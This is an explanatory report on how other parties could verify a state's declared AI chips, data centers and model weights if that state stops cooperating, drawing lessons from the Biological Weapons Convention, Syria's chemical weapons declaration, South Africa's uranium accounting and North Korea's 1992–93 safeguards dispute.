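# Verifying declared AI compute and model weights when a state stops cooperating

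## What is declared, and what it means to stop cooperating

Arms-control agreements often begin with each state formally declaring what it holds. The other parties, or an inspectorate acting for them, then compare the declaration with what they can observe. Several groups of researchers have proposed the same arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which a state would declare its AI chips, the data centers that house them and its largest models, and others would check. No such agreement is in force between states. Most of the proposals deal with checking while every party cooperates. If a state stops cooperating, the other parties have to work out how much of its declaration they can still confirm.

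### Chips, data centers and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work an AI model requires. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A chip that works two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5. The result depends on what is measured, because one chip may beat another by a factor of two in arithmetic but by much less in memory. Two honest states could therefore declare identical sets of chips and report different totals, unless the agreement fixes the conversion table in advance.

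A data center is a building full of such chips, with the power, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work on one job. That job is either training a model or running one. In training, a program feeds the model a huge body of data and adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs improve, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both, so a chip count gives an upper limit on what a state can do but doesn't show what it is using the chips for.

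Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a file. Once other people have downloaded copies, the original developer has only a limited ability to control or withdraw them, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026. He was talking about weights that companies publish, but secret weights are just as easy to copy. A state that shows inspectors one copy, or deletes it in front of them, may have another elsewhere. Chips are easier to track. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, build their schemes around chips because a physical asset is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

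### What a declaration could contain

A full declaration would probably have four parts: the number of chips by type and site, the power capacity of each site, the large training runs that took place there, and the models that the state or its companies hold. The parts constrain one another, and a little arithmetic shows how. The computation that goes into a training run is roughly

C = N × s × u × t

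where N is the number of chips, s the speed of one chip in operations per second, u the fraction of that speed that the chips achieve in practice, and t the duration in seconds. An H100 manages about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, working for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at full speed they could not reach 8 × 10²⁵. A state that declared a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips in those 90 days would have made a mistake somewhere, or would have more chips than it admitted to. Such comparisons catch careless lies. A careful government would adjust all four parts together.

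Proposals differ on how small a site the declaration must cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, developers could get around a declaration that covers only big sites by training at smaller ones, and including those would make the list of places to check much longer.

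Nuclear safeguards inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents at four sites, and inspectors visit all four and find 100,000. The declaration is correct, but if the state left out a fifth site, it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues divide the problem for AI along similar lines, into confirming that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether at known data centers or hidden ones. The second task is much harder because inspectors can't prove that there is no fifth site by visiting the first four, however often they go, though one good photograph could prove that there is. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

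The baseline is the last account of a state's holdings that inspectors confirmed, with its date and margin of error. If they finished counting the four sites on 1 March and trust the count to within 2 percent, the baseline is 98,000 to 102,000 H100-equivalents as of 1 March. It does not reflect any later changes. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another state without its consent. For example, a satellite might photograph a new electrical substation and rows of cooling units next to an undeclared building.

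### Four grades of non-cooperation

Non-cooperation ranges from ignoring a letter to formally leaving the agreement. The losses in this table are cumulative, so each row includes the losses in the rows above it. "Outside sources" means satellites, intelligence services, foreign suppliers' records, and people who leave the country and share what they know.

| Grade | What the other parties lose | What they still have |
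|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | Explanations, such as where a batch of chips went or what a new building is for | Visits, staff interviews, readings from installed devices, outside sources |
| Refused visits | Physical counts, interviews on site, checks that the devices are intact | Remote readings, the last baseline, outside sources |
| Disabled monitoring | Readings from chips, network taps and power sensors | The last baseline, stored records, outside sources |
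| Withdrawal | The legal right to ask, visit or monitor, and all future declarations | Old declarations and records, outside sources |

A state need not go through these stages in order, and in practice it can be hard to tell one from another. A ministry that doesn't answer a question, for example, may be slow or may be hiding something, and the other parties can't easily tell which until a deadline passes. In the meantime they still have their inspectors and instruments, so they lack an explanation for the discrepancy but keep the record of it.

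Refused visits do more damage than the table suggests, because they also make the remaining checks less reliable. A power meter inside a data center may keep transmitting for months after the last inspection, but the state could tamper with it during that time, and no outsider could examine the seal on its casing. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers have yet to design and manufacture. Until such enclosures exist and have survived serious attempts to break them, the other parties should trust a remote reading less with every month since the last visit.

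When the state disables the monitoring as well, as nuclear inspectors experienced in Iran, the remote readings stop and the baseline begins to age with nothing to refresh it. The effect on the AI proposals would be severe. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do;
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
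- sensors outside the chips, for example for power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so combining them gives a good deal of redundancy. This design is strong against a state that cheats while formally cooperating, but much weaker against one that stops cooperating, because most of the layers fail together. The first three need equipment that the state can unplug, and interviews need the state to let inspectors meet people. Some restrictions inside a chip could keep working without any connection, but they would limit the chip without reporting on it. Whistleblowers could still provide some information if they can get a message out or leave the country. Only intelligence work continues much as before. Baker and colleagues note that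 states may be able to do it unilaterally, but that its effectiveness is unclear and its findings are harder for third parties to verify. They class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than any of the six layers.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgment. They distinguish cooperative verification, in which the checked state actively tries to demonstrate its compliance, from unilateral verification, which works without that state's cooperation. They think unilateral methods can show the broad outline of what a state is doing, such as its investments in computing and power supply. But states have no reliable way to learn the details of each other's computations, so they consider unilateral verification of limited use for rules about what happens on the chips. This suggests that when a state stops cooperating, outsiders can still check some of what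 it declared about sites and power capacity, less of what it declared about chip counts, and hardly any of what it declared about training runs and models.

Withdrawal is the most dramatic step politically, but it may deprive the other parties of little information they had not already lost. A state could leave an agreement and still let inspectors in, or remain a member for years and block all verification. Withdrawal does, however, end the state's obligations. Cold War arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, a state that left would be free to roof over its cooling equipment and jam whatever it could. The agreement can also attach consequences to steps before withdrawal. Baker and colleagues point out that it could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural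 violation, whatever the state turns out to have been hiding.

### States that make chips and states that buy them

How useful outside sources are depends heavily on where a state gets its chips. If it imports all of its advanced chips, the sellers' invoices, shipping documents and export licences stay abroad even if the state expels every inspector. Other governments can estimate the maximum number of chips the state holds by adding up its imports and subtracting chips that were re-exported or wore out, with smuggling as the main source of error.

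A state that makes its own advanced chips keeps the equivalent records at home. Outsiders then have to estimate its output from what the factories need, such as foreign manufacturing equipment and memory, and from what analysts find when they take apart finished products. The resulting estimate is usually a wide range. The United States doesn't fully fit either type, because its companies design the leading chips but factories in Taiwan make most of them.

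China is the most important case, and it is moving from buying chips to making them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, which he called the company's second tier, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and he thought it was "probably many years behind". Bessent speaks for one side of the dispute, and his remark is about the quality of Chinese chips, so it gives little idea of how many China makes. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump making the opposite point the same day, that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

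Export controls may well slow China down, but they may also make its chip holdings harder to count. Other governments can see records of the chips China imports, but not of the domestic chips that replace them.

Rented computing power also complicates what a state should declare. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent capacity. A declaration that lists only chips on a state's own territory would omit this capacity, so an agreement has to specify whether chips are counted by location or by user. Rented chips are easier to check, though, because they are in a third country, and the renter's refusal to cooperate changes little as long as the host government is willing to help.

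### The position in late 2026

The technical proposals are further along than the politics, though neither is close to a working system. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware inside data centers and a jointly verified data center to run confidential checks. Baker and colleagues think the personnel-based layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could get around the layers on and near the chips until research makes substantial progress. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of Harack's co-authors, has helped write a draft agreement that includes an article on inspections.

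A joint US-Chinese expert paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), followed on 24 November 2026. Its twelve contributors ask how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these rely respectively on people with a right to inspect, evidence that a developer can produce about its own work, and equipment in the chips or the data center. All three seem to need the checked state's participation at some stage. The contributors write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry. The paper binds no government, but it shows experts from both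 countries working on the same list of methods.

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They had already held a first session by the time of Xi's visit, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and the next was due before the end of November.

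Little has visibly come of it since. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three things followed from the trip:

- Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.
- Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work.
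- The United States, China and Russia issued a joint statement. The subjects that The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists for it are United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. AI is not among them.

By early December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

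None of these undertakings, as the two governments have described them, requires a state to declare any chips or models. The incident channel comes closest, but a government could report every incident without disclosing how many data centers it has. In mid-November the two sides had not yet agreed on what "incident" means, and Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, was still urging them to settle which incidents they must report. Governments do have some of the information a declaration would need. Chinese regulators, for example, can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but no foreign government has a right to see what they find.

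There is little sign that this will change soon. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

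## Arms-control declarations that were never confirmed

The evidence about unconfirmed declarations comes from agreements on older weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange declaration forms every year, but nobody has the right to check them. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had inspectors, but kept them from finishing their work until rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. South Africa, by contrast, gave nuclear inspectors a list of its uranium in 1991 and helped them check the list.

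### The yearly forms on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. To make up for some of this, the members agreed in 1986 to send one another information every year, and in 1991 they enlarged the list. The forms are due on 15 April and cover:

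- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and biodefence programmes;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- policy on publishing research;
- national laws on dangerous organisms;
- offensive and defensive programmes since 1946;
- factories that make human vaccines.

Governments fill in declaration forms that cover a laboratory's buildings, staff and budget, but not how much anthrax it holds. A microbiologist can grow a large stock from one vial within days, so a declared quantity would be nearly useless. Buildings, staff and budgets change more slowly and are harder to hide.

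For years fewer than half of the members submitted forms, and the number has since risen to only about a hundred out of nearly 190. A UN office in Geneva with a handful of staff collects and circulates the forms, but it has no mandate to analyse them or ask about gaps. Nobody can conclude much from a missing form, because many of the absent states are small countries with no biodefence programme and few officials to fill in the forms.

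The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three states that keep its official texts. At about the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Soviet officials submitted yearly declarations under the Convention from 1987 while the work continued.

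Other governments had reason for suspicion well before that. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Moscow blamed infected meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak the following year. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They worked out where the victims had been on the day of exposure and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of a military microbiology site. Livestock had died further along the same line. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, had already described the programme from the inside after defecting to Britain in 1989.

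In 1992 Russia declared on the form for past programmes that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme from 1946 until March of that year. American and British officials thought the declaration understated production and stockpiling. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites. Teams visited civilian laboratories over the next two years, but Russia never opened its military institutes and the arrangement lapsed. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's later forms don't show what became of the programme.

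Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have had to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to a random selection of them, and admit investigators to suspected sites. The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters thought the protocol would still make cheating harder, because a government could no longer safely hide a weapons programme inside a declared laboratory. The negotiations collapsed without the United States. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group, which has taken up verification again.

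### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It joined to ward off airstrikes, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 1,230 unfilled munitions to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Foreign ships took the chemicals away in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

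Syria had left things out of its declaration. From 2014 a small group at the OPCW, the Declaration Assessment Team, compared the declaration with laboratory samples, documents and interviews. Syria had declared one production site as never used, but in 2020 the team concluded that Syria had produced nerve agents there or loaded them into weapons. Syrian officials often changed their account when the team confronted them with such findings, and by 2021 they had amended the declaration 17 times. A laboratory result that contradicted an earlier version could then raise further questions about the amended one.

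The inspectors couldn't force Syria to resolve the gaps in its declaration. According to *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), by November 2020 the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials without settling all the questions. In July 2020 the organisation's executive council had given Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights. That summer Syria reported that an airstrike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that the OPCW was keeping as evidence from a 2018 attack. Inspectors had last seen them at a different site, about 60 kilometres away.

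After Assad fell, the new authorities let OPCW inspectors in. Between March 2025 and May 2026 the inspectors visited more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts, the OPCW reported. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the organisation had information that pointed to over 100 more. Samples from some rotting, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and later samples from the same barrels contained a second one. Even with a willing government, 75 undeclared cylinders went missing. Syria told the inspectors about the location near Aleppo where the cylinders had been, and the army opened an investigation.

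The largest find came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. Inspectors and Syrian teams located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. In *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, Hammoud (2026) wrote for Syria's state news agency that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013 and the bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The match doesn't show when Syria made these bombs, but it should have declared any that existed in 2013 and should not have made any after that.

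In June Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In July the OPCW's executive council approved a plan for verifying the destruction and restored Syria's suspended rights. In August inspectors checked that the stored items matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. The bombs were empty, so the immediate gain in safety was modest.

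Russia, Assad's former ally, has not accepted the OPCW's account of his government. Its UN ambassador said that the inspectors had dragged the matter out for political reasons and should back their statements with "clear, verifiable evidence", according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). That position has been harder to defend since May 2026. Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming the old ones, but the inspectors have now handled the bombs themselves, and the OPCW's designated laboratories have analysed the second set of samples from the barrels.

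The account of Syria's chemical weapons program is still far from complete. By May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014. At the pace of the first fourteen months, visiting a hundred locations would take nearly six years. In early November a team identified what it believed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). Syria had by then handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, a Syrian minister said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Someone has to read these documents, but the OPCW is short of money. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), it lacked a quarter of its $91 million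 annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full dues, and its director-general planned to pause operational work in December, including deployments to Syria.

Some of the evidence no longer exists because Israel bombed known stockpiles after Assad's fall to keep armed groups from seizing them. Syria's ambassador to the UN complained that later Israeli strikes forced inspectors to cancel visits (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts his country will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration". His admission is more believable because his government wants the file closed.

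### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. At the end of October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear safeguards, a list of all its nuclear material. The list included the uranium from the dismantled bombs but didn't mention the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them only in March 1993, after inspectors had been working for well over a year.

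Inspectors could weigh and sample the nuclear material South Africa had declared. They had to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country could have produced to find out whether anything was missing from the declaration. South Africa had made all its bomb material at one pilot plant, which it closed in February 1990, and the plant's operating records had survived.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant divides this feed into a small amount of product, rich in uranium-235, and a large amount of waste, or tails, with little of it. The plant doesn't create or destroy any uranium-235, so the quantities have to balance:

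F × f = P × p + T × t

Here F, P and T are the weights of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. For example, if a plant has processed 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, the feed contained 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If 99,600 kilograms of tails remain, at 0.40 percent uranium-235, they hold about 398 kilograms of it. The other 400 kilograms of uranium, the product, should therefore contain about 313 kilograms of uranium-235. If the state can show inspectors only 250 kilograms, they have good reason to ask about the missing 63.

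The weak point is the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. If they contain 0.375 percent uranium-235 rather than 0.40 percent, they hold 25 kilograms less of it, which must have gone somewhere else. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. A tiny error in measuring the tails can therefore make a bomb's worth of uranium-235 appear to be missing, or hide the fact that it is.

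The first calculations for South Africa showed apparent discrepancies, and the inspectors went back through more than a decade of operating records to explain them. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. A year later, after de Klerk had disclosed the bomb program and inspectors had checked the records of the bombs' dismantling, the agency judged the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the enrichment plant could have made. It did not reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use until about 2010.

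The inspectors worked in close to ideal conditions. The government offered access to almost any site they asked for, one plant had made all of the bomb material, and its staff had kept good records. Officials had shredded most of the weapon design documents before the announcement, but the inspectors could manage without them because they needed to know how much material had gone in and out. Comparable methods also worked in North Korea, a less willing state, where inspectors found that the 1992 declaration didn't match their samples.

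For a data center, electricity readings could serve the same purpose as the feed records. The electricity a site has used limits how many chip-hours it can have run, and its logs of computing jobs should account for most of those chip-hours. But a few percent of a very large site's output could be a substantial training run, so small errors would matter here too.

### What a state commits itself to

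The old Syrian government had left the rockets that inspectors found out of its declaration, which was a clear violation. Possessing them was also illegal. An omission would matter more for AI, because owning 50,000 chips is lawful today and would probably remain so under most agreements. Other governments could object to an undeclared hall full of chips mainly because the state had promised to list it.

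Inspectors also learn from a declaration where to start. The Declaration Assessment Team could take samples at the sites Syria had declared, ask who had worked there and compare the answers. The team noticed the supposedly unused facility this way, because Syria had listed it. A state that lies in its declaration still has to include some real sites to be believed, and traces at those sites may point to others. The declaration forms on biological weapons are much less useful for this, since no one has a right to follow them up on site.

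An unconfirmed declaration can also contain admissions, which deserve more trust than its denials. Russia gained little prestige by declaring in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years, so the admission is probably true. Its silence on stockpiles is weak evidence that there were none, because it could have left them out whether or not they existed. A government's admission that it had carried out a training run above an agreed limit would likewise deserve more trust than a denial. But a state that wants to look strong may exaggerate how many chips it has.

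A declaration can take a long time to prove useful. Thirteen years passed between the deaths in Sverdlovsk and Meselson's visit, and more than twelve between Syria's declaration and the find of May 2026. By then, in both cases, the government that had made the false statements was gone. Most AI chips would be obsolete in far less time. An early declaration could still help historians and courts, but it would be less useful to other governments deciding what to do next month.

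### False assurance

Some critics think a declaration nobody can confirm is worse than none, because it encourages other governments to relax. Syria's case supports their view. In July 2014 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said on television that the deal had got all the chemical weapons out. In January 2017 the national security adviser, Susan Rice, still said it had succeeded in making Syria give up its stockpile. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun came less than three months later.

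OPCW reports described the destruction of *declared* chemicals and noted month after month that the declaration had gaps. Politicians gave a false assurance by leaving out the word "declared". This is a reason to publish separate verdicts on correctness and completeness, in wording that is hard to shorten, such as "everything on the list was there, and we don't know what was not on the list." Some ministers may still claim success, but journalists and opponents could quote the verdicts back to them.

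The objection fits the Soviet case less well. The biological programme had been growing for more than a decade before the first yearly forms, so the forms can't have lulled anybody in that period. If Western governments were too relaxed in the 1970s, it was because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. The forms of 1987 to 1991 may have made the Soviet Union look a little more respectable, but American officials had been accusing it of violations since 1980 and continued to do so.

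Even Syria's incomplete declaration led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad's forces could otherwise have used. Accepting it would have been a mistake only if other governments had then stopped looking for the undeclared chemicals, or had given up a penalty that would have achieved more. Nobody can know whether airstrikes in 2013 would have achieved more.

Analysts who know that a state has declared 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute may start adjusting their own estimates towards that figure, particularly if their evidence is poor. Governments could guard against this by having some analysts estimate the total without seeing the declaration, then comparing their estimate with the declared figure.

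### Chips, weights and seed cultures

How much of this experience applies to AI depends on what is being declared. Chips resemble uranium and munitions in the ways that matter most for counting, while model weights are more like the seed cultures that laboratories use to grow bacteria or viruses.

| Item | Can the owner rebuild a stock from a small hidden part? | Are there quantities to compare? | What does destruction in front of inspectors achieve? |
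|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No | Feed, product and tails | Removes that material |
| Chemical munitions | No | Some, such as purchases of ingredients | Removes those munitions |
| Seed cultures | Yes, often within days | Hardly any | Little, if another vial exists |
| AI chips | No | Factory output, sales and power use | Removes those chips |
| Model weights | Yes, by copying the file | Computing power used in training, but nothing for copies | Little, if another copy exists |

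Being countable does not make chips easy to verify. Syria's bombs were large metal objects that were easy to count, yet they stayed hidden for years. Counting helps inspectors who have reached the right building or who know from other records how many items there should be. Inspectors in South Africa had such records because one plant had produced all the bomb material. If a state imports its AI chips, the sellers' invoices could serve the same purpose.

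Even an honest state may be unable to confirm that its declaration of model weights is complete. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at a US government laboratory near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. The United States had nothing to gain by hiding them. A large AI company may similarly have lost track of backups, test versions and copies on rented servers.

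Weights are in some ways harder to control than germs, because every copy is exact and needs no freezer, and even a large model fits on a portable drive. But a stored model is of little use by itself. A state needs a great many chips to run a very capable one on many tasks at once, just as a Soviet plant needed fermenters and drying equipment to turn a vial of anthrax into a weapon. The biological declaration forms covered laboratories and vaccine factories but not vials. An AI agreement could similarly have states declare how many chips they have, and declare each large model together with the machines that trained it and the machines that run it.

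## Requests, deadlines and inspection demands

An inspectorate that doubts a declaration usually begins by asking the state to explain. If the state does not answer, the inspectorate needs rules on how long it must wait and what it may do next. The nuclear, chemical and test-ban treaties all have such rules, which differ mainly in who can stop an inspection and how long a state can stall.

### The nuclear procedure

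States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Nearly all of these agreements follow a model that the agency issued in 1972 as document INFCIRC/153. Under the IAEA's model, inspectors who can't get an explanation have five steps open to them:

1. The agency asks the state to expand on or clarify one of its reports (paragraph 69).
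2. If the agency still lacks the information it needs, it may make a special inspection (paragraph 73). This means extra visits, access to places that routine inspectors can't enter, or both.
3. The agency and the state consult about the inspection "forthwith" (paragraph 77). The agency needs the state's agreement to enter additional places.
4. If the state won't agree, the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay (paragraph 18).
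5. If the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, the Board may report this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly (paragraph 19).

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires inspectors to give 24 hours' or a week's notice of most routine visits, and it gives a state 30 days to accept or reject a proposed inspector. But it sets no deadline for a state to answer a question, finish a consultation or admit a special inspection. The IAEA Board must also give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before reporting that state. A government can therefore keep talking for months without refusing anything.

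There is a case for this patience. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in April 1993 that many reports contain mistakes and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA 1993). But it has limits. A state can take most disputes to arbitration, but under the IAEA's wording it can't use arbitration to delay an urgent demand or to contest a finding under paragraph 19. The Board can also refer the matter because the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb.

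### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea submitted its initial declaration on 4 May 1992. Until then, the IAEA had officially known of only one small research reactor and a test assembly. The declaration added a working 5-megawatt reactor, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted plutonium at the plant only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

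Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the extraction. The isotopes in both should have matched the same fuel, because their mix depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. By July 1992 the agency could see that they did not match. The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown the inspectors. Blix compared the samples to two gloves from different pairs. He couldn't tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

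Chemists can also work out when someone separated a batch of plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

R = e^(λt) − 1, with λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.048 per year

The ratio is about 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. If a state truthfully says that all its plutonium comes from a single extraction, every sample should give the same age. The agency's analyses in North Korea suggested several extractions.

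The agency asked to see two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to be connected with waste, and officials visited briefly on 11 and 14 September. One site had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, their hosts showed them what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite images taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other images showed a second apparent waste store at Nyongbyon and its road being covered with earth that autumn and planted with trees and shrubs. According to Fischer, the United States had supplied the images.

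Blix cared about the waste because inspectors may find it even when they can't hope to find the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Model weights are similar in that the file is easy to hide, but the training run that produced it needed a great many chips and a lot of electricity.

For two months the agency tried to arrange an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would accept more readily than a special inspection. The dates below come from Blix's briefing and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

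| Date | The IAEA | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 1992 | Asks to visit both waste sites and take samples | Calls sampling not "normal" on such a visit, but doesn't refuse |
| 9 January 1993 | Refers for the first time to the articles on special inspections | Resists, but accepts a visit by senior officials |
| 20–22 January | Explains in Pyongyang that it can't confirm the declaration | Declines access, saying that the sites are military |
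| 9 February | Formally requests a special inspection of the two sites | Offers more talks in Vienna |
| 25 February | The Board declares access essential and urgent, and asks Blix to report within a month | On 10 March, cites a US–South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war" |
| 12 March | Replies that the safeguards agreement stays in force for now | Announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
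| 18–19 March | The Board repeats its demand, and Blix warns that he will report non-compliance | On 30 March, offers to consult, but not about special inspections |
| 1 April | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the matter to the Security Council | |

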